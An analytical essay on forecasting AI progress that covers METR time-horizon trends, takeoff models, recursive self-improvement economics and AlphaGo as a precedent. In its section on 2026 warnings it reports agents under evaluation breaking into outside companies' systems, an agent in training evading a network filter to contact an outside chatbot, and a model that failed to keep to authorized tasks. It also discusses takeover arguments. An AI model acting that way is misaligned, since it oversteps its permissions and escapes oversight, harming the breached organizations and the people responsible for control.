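METR warned in the September 2026 version of its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR (2026), in the January update, Time Horizon 1.1, used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed completing only five of those 31, and the other lengths were estimates. If a model solves most of the long tasks, researchers can only guess how far beyond them its horizon lies. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

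### Which trend to extrapolate

The 2025 paper found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates fell between these two. AISI's was 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in May 2026, and Anthropic's was roughly four months in June.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over a two-year delay | Time from 8-hour to 167-hour tasks |
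|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019–2025, original paper | 12-fold | 30 months |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, January 2026 table | 48-fold | 19 months |
| 4 months | Readings of May and June 2026 | 64-fold | 17.5 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 table | 290-fold | 13 months |

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. If the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time doubles every four months, it would grow from a day's work to a month's work in about a year and a half. On the oldest trend, this would take two and a half years. The forecasts for a two-year delay differ by a factor of about 25, even though they all extend straight lines through the same kind of data.

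One reason to prefer the shorter window is that progress may have sped up in late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models. They train these models heavily by *reinforcement learning*, rewarding the model when its answers turn out to be right. But *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. A developer can raise that share from 1% to 50% very quickly, but it can't then raise it fiftyfold again.

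Changing the tasks also increased the measured growth rate. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made growth between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably measure a slightly different trend.

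Errors in the latest horizon matter less than errors in the slope. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in the task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and it could not rule out a cut of up to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% cut delays the forecast milestones by two months and a 60% cut by a little over five. For much the same reason, Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. But if the errors mainly inflate the newest models' horizons, as METR suspected, correcting them also flattens the slope.

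Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal steps on METR's scale mean equal progress. He reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 less impressive than it looked, because much of it took place in the easy range. But it doesn't explain the pace afterward, when the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, outside the easy range, although the estimate relies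 on only two models.

A forecast from early 2026 also supports the faster trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, said that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that month-old forecasts already seemed much too conservative. In May, METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The seven-month trend was probably too slow by then, but nobody could say by how much because the measurements had reached the upper limit of the test.

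In November, METR replaced the test with the one described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It also added tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

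### Whether real work follows the trend

A horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to other kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so work of this kind would lag by a little over two years if it improved at the same rate as software tasks, though these figures don't show whether it does.

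Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also argues that the tasks are poor imitations of software work. A program can score all of them, they don't involve other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. He adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to take "16 hours" to mean that a model can replace a programmer for two days. They are weaker objections to the growth rate, because an unrealistic test can still detect improvement if the gap between the test and real work stays about the same.

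Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI to estimate that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field might need only a tenth as long. But Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict.

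OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives evidence for the opposite conclusion at lower success rates. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Doubling every four months would have made it 3.4 times as long, but the published task-length bands are too wide to show whether it grew that much.

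These findings are compatible if AI has been getting better at hard tasks faster than it has become reliable at easy ones. An employer who needs an assistant to be right nearly every time would then see slow progress, while someone who can tolerate many failures, such as a thief or a research group that checks every result, would see fast progress. Slow gains in reliability probably give society more time to adapt to AI in ordinary jobs, but less protection against misuse.

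### Whether a short lead could be decisive

Fast growth might also leave one developer or country far ahead of the rest, even if everyone progresses smoothly. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

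He began with military history, where iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress will take only 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that length are common in technology. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

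Kokotajlo argued that a leading project can stay ahead even if it can't invent more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use whatever the others publish, and the leader also has its own secrets, so it needs to produce only a modest share of new ideas.

He later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 50 ideas a year, so the rival is two years behind. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 500 ideas a year and the same 100 secrets give the leader a lead of only about ten weeks. So if the leader produces little of the progress itself, its lead in time shrinks just as a shorter lead becomes enough to win.

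If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in time stays constant. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Similarly, a one-year lead at the start would still be one year when progress had become fast enough for a year to be decisive. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much of the research is secret and how much the leading company does. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be doing enough to gain a decisive lead. He also reports that Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a government instead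 of fighting one.

By late 2026 there was some evidence of both secrecy and close competition. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had trained three unreleased models between July and October, all stronger than its public ones. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. This is the hoarding that Kokotajlo described. But OpenAI matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network attack within about a month. If the length of tasks that AIs can complete doubles every four months, a one-month lead means tasks 19% longer, and a six-month lead means tasks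 2.8 times as long. Neither lead looks decisive, unless it gives the leader an enormously important ability that its rivals still lack.

### The warnings of 2026

Gradualists reply that a smooth path gives people warnings and time to adapt. Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that people would adapt, citing Covid-19. Its waves were smooth and fairly predictable, yet regulators moved at a leisurely pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories. The example does not entirely support him, because regulators authorized the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, far sooner than usual.

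The summer of 2026 provided a test with AI itself. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also breached three organizations during tests. On 31 August, the company said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

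These pauses began quickly but were short. At a four-month doubling time, a complete two-week halt would forgo about 8% growth, and OpenAI's halt covered only part of its work. On 1 September the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach its "Critical" level of danger in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The response later that month was stronger. On 20 September an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests. This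 is the best evidence for the gradualists, since a developer found a fault in a system that was not yet capable of catastrophe and gave up a planned product because of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of a slowdown, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump as opponents.

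On 29 September, eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents a few days earlier, and on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". By contrast, a European Union law in force since July postponed the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, long enough for four doublings, although those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit.

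Something that doubles every four months grows by a little over half in eleven weeks. By that standard, even the government was not slow to respond. But it produced only a set of promises in that time, and a binding law would probably have taken as long as New York's. The companies acted within weeks because they could act alone, on systems they controlled, after incidents that embarrassed them. A real slowdown would also require each company to trust its rivals to stop, which none of them had to do in these cases.

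Events after early October make the lag look more serious. Anthropic had set a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached this point. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR reported on 5 November that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, wrote in a comment Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR's range includes values below two, so she may be wrong. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the time between one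 warning and the next will shrink.

At OpenAI, documented working weeks spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the July attack. OpenAI also reports that its median researcher's daily use of AI agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October. Some of that increase may be a rebound from the pause, and working weeks and spending on agents are not directly comparable. Still, the warnings increased safety work without visibly reducing the company's use of AI to build more AI.

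One way around the delays of legislation is to agree in advance on a response that takes effect when a measurement reaches a set level. But the response can't begin until somebody has made the measurement, and governments need to be able to check the result. METR's measurement took most of a season, and the redactions leave outsiders relying largely on METR's judgment.

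## Self-improvement and the point at which it sustains itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the argument assumes this step can repeat, with each AI creating a successor that is better at AI research than itself.

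Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*. Forethought applies the term even when people still do almost all the work, whereas Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in Forethought's sense, but Anthropic wrote that in its own sense it had not arrived and was not inevitable. The important question for the takeoff debate is whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and how abruptly that could start.

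### The nuclear pile

Christiano had written that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work that way. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. One initial split therefore leads to a total of

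1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

In a nuclear pile, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. One initial fission leads to a total of 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the reaction continues until something else stops it. Yudkowsky's example was the change from 0.999 to 1.001, a tiny change in the pile that makes an enormous difference to its output. In AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible.

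AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that the nuclear comparison concerns a single pile, which does very little as people add material to it and then, past a critical mass, reacts much faster than they can. This is easy to confuse with the leap in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought.

Yudkowsky also argued from history that a mediocre self-improving AI might precede a great one by a month, or possibly an hour. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time by the standards of evolution.

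### Christiano's crossover

Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it could improve itself about as fast as they could improve it. He saw no reason this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds, since an AI that took a year to double them would already match human progress.

Suppose human researchers contribute 1 unit of progress a year and AI's contribution doubles annually, starting at one eighth of a unit. Total progress in each of the first five years is then about 1.13, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 units. AI overtakes people in the fifth year, but research has been speeding up noticeably since the second or third. For AI to overtake people without warning, its contribution would have to jump from almost nothing to far more than theirs.

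He thought culture had overtaken biological evolution in the same way, at a time when both were changing people at similar speeds. Yudkowsky disagreed and doubted that anyone could say when in prehistory human intelligence was exactly as fast as evolution.

In a later discussion, a defender of Yudkowsky compared AI to a steam engine with a vital part missing. The engine moves only as fast as people push it until someone adds the part, and then it accelerates past 20 kilometers an hour without ever cruising at that speed. Another commenter replied that the first steam engines were wasteful pumps, and that it took many improvements before one could move its own weight. The second comparison fits better if an AI that can do only part of a researcher's work is still useful, and by 2026 such AIs clearly were.

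Christiano also imagined rapid acceleration. He suggested that once AI had doubled the pace of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the pace is 2 times the original after 12 months, 4 times after 18 and 8 times after 21. The intervals add up to 24 months, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite speed, so some limit must take over. Both men could therefore imagine an explosion, but they disagreed about whether a year or so of visible, moderate acceleration would come first.

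Yudkowsky asked whether a single slow step, such as journal editors approving papers, would make Christiano's prediction wrong. Christiano said he meant the speed of the whole process, including delays, and that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept the process slow permanently.

### The length of a cycle

The sum for the pile gives the total output but not how long it takes. At *k* = 1.001, the reaction needs 693 generations to double. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second, so the doubling happens almost at once, but AI generations are much longer.

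| *k* | Cycles to double | With six-month cycles | With one-week cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 693 | 347 years | 13 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 years | 7 weeks |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 10 months | 12 days |
| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 1 week |

If each cycle meant training a new large model, a *k* slightly above 1 would therefore change almost nothing within a human lifetime. A sudden takeoff requires a *k* well above 1, very short cycles, or both. Yudkowsky had reason to expect short cycles, because an AI could read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, none of which people can do with their brains. Software around a model can change in hours, but retraining the model usually takes much longer.

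Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. His version of *k* is

*k* = *χa*/*σ*

where *a* is how much better AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Spending more on research speeds everything up but leaves this ratio unchanged. With unlimited spending, the amplification approaches a maximum rate of (ln *k*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the length of a cycle. The doubling times in the table correspond to that maximum.

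AI can progress quickly while *k* is below 1, because companies are spending heavily, and *k* can pass 1 without any visible change in the trend. Burtsev concludes that we cannot tell from the slope of a benchmark curve whether *k* has passed 1. He also shows that *k* may fall below 1 again as improvements within one way of building AI get harder to find.

Companies can also pass the threshold together when none has passed it alone. Suppose that at each of two companies, one unit of improvement leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at its rival, which copies the idea. Neither company's improvement would sustain itself alone, but the combined factor is 1.1. If secrecy halves the copying, the factor falls to 0.9. Secrecy may help the leader keep its lead while slowing the industry.

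### A growth model with diminishing returns

Economists usually study this question with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *S* = *a* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

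The constant *a* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers raises the pace by only 62%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can expand their research teams and budgets. Once AI does it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises with *S*. If *R* is proportional to *S*, the growth rate is proportional to

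*S*^(λ − β)

It rises as software improves only if λ/β exceeds 1. The table uses λ = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| β | λ/β | Months for each of the first four doublings of *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.4 | 1.75 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4 |

In the top row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so Good's conclusion does not follow from automation alone. In the bottom row, the doublings add up to infinite progress in a little over five years.

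The bottom row also reproduces Christiano's pattern, with the pace of progress doubling after 32 months, again after another 16, and again after another 8. In this model the intervals halve whenever λ/β exceeds 1. The exact value of λ/β affects how long the first interval lasts, and so how much warning people get.

The model gives less support to the comparison with a pile that suddenly becomes self-sustaining. If λ exceeds β by only 0.01, a thousandfold improvement in software raises the growth rate by about 7%, and if λ falls short by 0.01, the same improvement lowers it by about 7%. The two cases eventually diverge widely, but they would look nearly the same over any period that researchers could study. A sudden change would have to come from something else, such as AI taking over a large part of the research all at once.

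Estimates of past software progress rule out the simplest kind of explosion, in which new ideas make further ideas so much easier to find that progress speeds up even with a fixed number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that past progress does not meet this condition without additional feedback. Any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from AI's contribution to research.

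### Chips, experiments and slow components

AI researchers need chips as well as ideas. By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides final training runs. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labor and on experiments, so that

*R* = √(AI labor × experiments)

If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the labor raises *R* by only 41%. The condition for acceleration becomes λ/(2β) > 1, so the bottom row's 1.75 falls to 0.875, below the threshold. If every idea needs its own experiment, extra AI researchers would soon add nothing. The limit would be weaker if they could pick better experiments or run them on smaller models. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labor can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

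Also, some methods help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that methods for the main stage of training had improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. If AI invented better methods while the supply of chips stayed fixed, many of those methods might help little until more chips arrived.

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the process than others, which can cause a spurt followed by a stall. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and even making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. For several months, such a spurt could look like the start of an explosion.

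Revenue creates a further loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys the chips and data to produce better AI. Davidson and colleagues showed in 2026 how to combine such loops with the software one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition in which the loops' strengths add up, so a software loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 would together exceed 1. But the economic loop is slower, because companies have to raise the money and build data centers, which favors the kind of takeoff Christiano described.

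### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether the software loop had passed 1. They measured ability by Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, and multiplied three numbers:

loop strength = *r* × *e* × 6.5

Here *r* is the return to research, λ/β in the earlier notation. The authors took it to be 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. The 6.5 converts efficiency into ability, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Each additional point increases research effort by a proportion *e*, which must exceed about 15% for the product to be above 1.

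They had no direct measurement of *e*, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% a point, which puts the loop at a little under 0.6. They concluded that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the loop seemed to be strengthening.

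That conclusion is fragile. They used a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else gives a loop strength of about 1.2. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

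The fourfold gain is also doubtful because, as the authors acknowledge, it relies on employees' own impressions. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would put the loop at about 0.3. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. The available data are therefore compatible with a loop well below 1 or already above it.

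### Systems that modify themselves

Experiments on AIs that change their own software or parameters test the loop more directly. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes AIDE², an agent that ran unattended for eight days and made seven successive improvements to itself. It also got better at tasks it hadn't seen. But nobody showed that the improved version was better at finding the next improvement, as *k* above 1 would require.

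Another article on the site, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), describes a 27-billion-parameter model that directly edited its own parameters. Its score on unseen math problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, improving in eight consecutive rounds, but smaller models either gained nothing or damaged themselves. The article also reports that in one analysis, checking proposed changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the total cost. At 75%, generating the proposals for free would cut the cost of a round by only a quarter.

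*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys work of this kind and reports a few limited settings in which systems improved how they produce later updates. It concludes that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. The experiments it covers use far less computing power than the largest companies have, so they are weak evidence about what happens inside those companies.

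### What AI companies report

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of its contribution to research. At Google, according to 虎嗅网, AI writes over 75% of production code, though only 11.9% of proposed code changes involved very little human interaction. Marcus objected in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI would require new ideas.

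Anthropic published a broader measure in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work went. If Claude had done 26% of a fixed workload instantly, people would still have had to do the other 74%, and the whole would have gone 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from Claude helping with work that people lead. In its August risk report, as Rodriguez recounts, Anthropic said it did not believe AI had doubled the company's pace of progress.

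OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The system is therefore a useful assistant but still some distance from being able to run the self-improvement loop alone.

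OpenAI also has its own index of how well its models can contribute to AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. But OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights, as 虎嗅网 notes, so outsiders can't tell how much the 16-point difference matters. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that in November OpenAI itself rated a later model, Astra 6.2, "High" for AI self-improvement.

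In September, Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* why none of this showed up in the results. He interpreted OpenAI's record on real research tasks as flat, but its success rates on tasks of two to eight hours had risen considerably by October, so his reading no longer holds for those tasks. His broader objection is sound, because a company can automate a growing share of its work for some time without its models improving any faster if the remaining steps limit the speed of progress.

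The strengths and weaknesses of the models also suggest where those steps are. According to system cards that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, where a program can check the answer. They often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so half the time.

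### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how fast the models themselves were improving answers part of Naam's question. Its central estimate, as reported in Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, is that they had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Months earlier, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

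METR had test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including unreleased ones. Plotted over time, the scores follow a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

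Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the effect on research work itself must be much larger, because AI does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data and researchers find the easiest ideas first. In the growth model, with λ at 0.7 and labor contributing half of research effort, doubling the pace of progress requires about seven times as much effective labor. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Both calculations depend on the assumed exponents, but they show that METR's estimate and the staff's are roughly compatible.

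The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% estimate. The estimate covers abilities that are easy to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI progress could accelerate on such tasks but be much slower on those that matter to the wider economy. Știrile ProTV reports that METR also said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

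Even so, a doubling is a large change. In a METR study in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration across AI by 2029, measured by the growth of effective computing power. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Little more than a year later, METR's estimate for one company is already close to twofold, though on a different measure.

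So far this looks more like Christiano's crossover than Yudkowsky's pile. AI had no clear benefit for engineers in early 2025 but was doing a substantial part of the research in 2026, and people noticed and measured the change as it happened. Yudkowsky's version remains possible if the decisive system works differently from current ones, or if cycles become much shorter once people are no longer involved. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the following year.

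The pace could double without the loop having passed 1, because handing work to AI can produce a single gain that then levels off. Such a gain would make the line bend once and then stay straight, although with so few models a gradual curve might look the same. If the acceleration sustains itself, the line should keep getting steeper without faster growth in chips or staff. On Christiano's schedule, a first doubling that took a year would be followed by a second within about six months.

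## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 as precedents

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has twice surprised a field with its progress on a single difficult task. Its Go programs beat a professional in 2015 and were far better than any human player by 2017. In 2020, its AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins much more accurately than any earlier method. Yudkowsky named both when Christiano asked in an essay for historical examples of the pattern behind a fast takeoff.

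### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A program can examine only a tiny share of the possible continuations, so it needs a good way to choose which ones to examine. The first AlphaGo had one neural network that suggested moves, trained partly on human games, and another that estimated who was winning. It used both to guide a search through likely continuations. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

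AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, learned without any human games. Its single network started by playing at random. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which let it find better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had selected and the winner of each game. Each improved network made the next round of searches stronger.

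After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the previous best version. DeepMind then generalized the method in AlphaZero and trained it separately on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from the rules of each game. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training.

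In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of his old argument with Hanson about "foom", slang for explosive self-improvement. The program had surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in days without using any of it. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, whereas Hanson had expected strong systems to need many specialized parts from many companies. And a single laboratory, DeepMind, had pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested that its rivals lacked either Google's specialized chips (TPUs) or the expertise to make existing ideas work.

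MIRI also stressed that AlphaGo Zero used only four TPUs, but that was the hardware it needed to play once trained. Training took far more. In three days, it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, a single four-TPU machine would have needed more than 12 years to play them all, so DeepMind must have used the equivalent of about 1,500 such machines at once.

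### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Players of Go and chess measure strength in *Elo* points. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes how the ratings of chess programs rose along a remarkably straight line for decades, even though computers were getting faster exponentially. Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo should count as exponential improvement. They had a point, since every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the shape of the curve depends partly on the scale.

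Christiano estimated in September 2021 that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before AlphaGo. The next table applies that rate to the ratings in DeepMind's papers.

| Program | Date | Elo | Gain over the previous row | Years needed at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program DeepMind tested | 2015 | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 |
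| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

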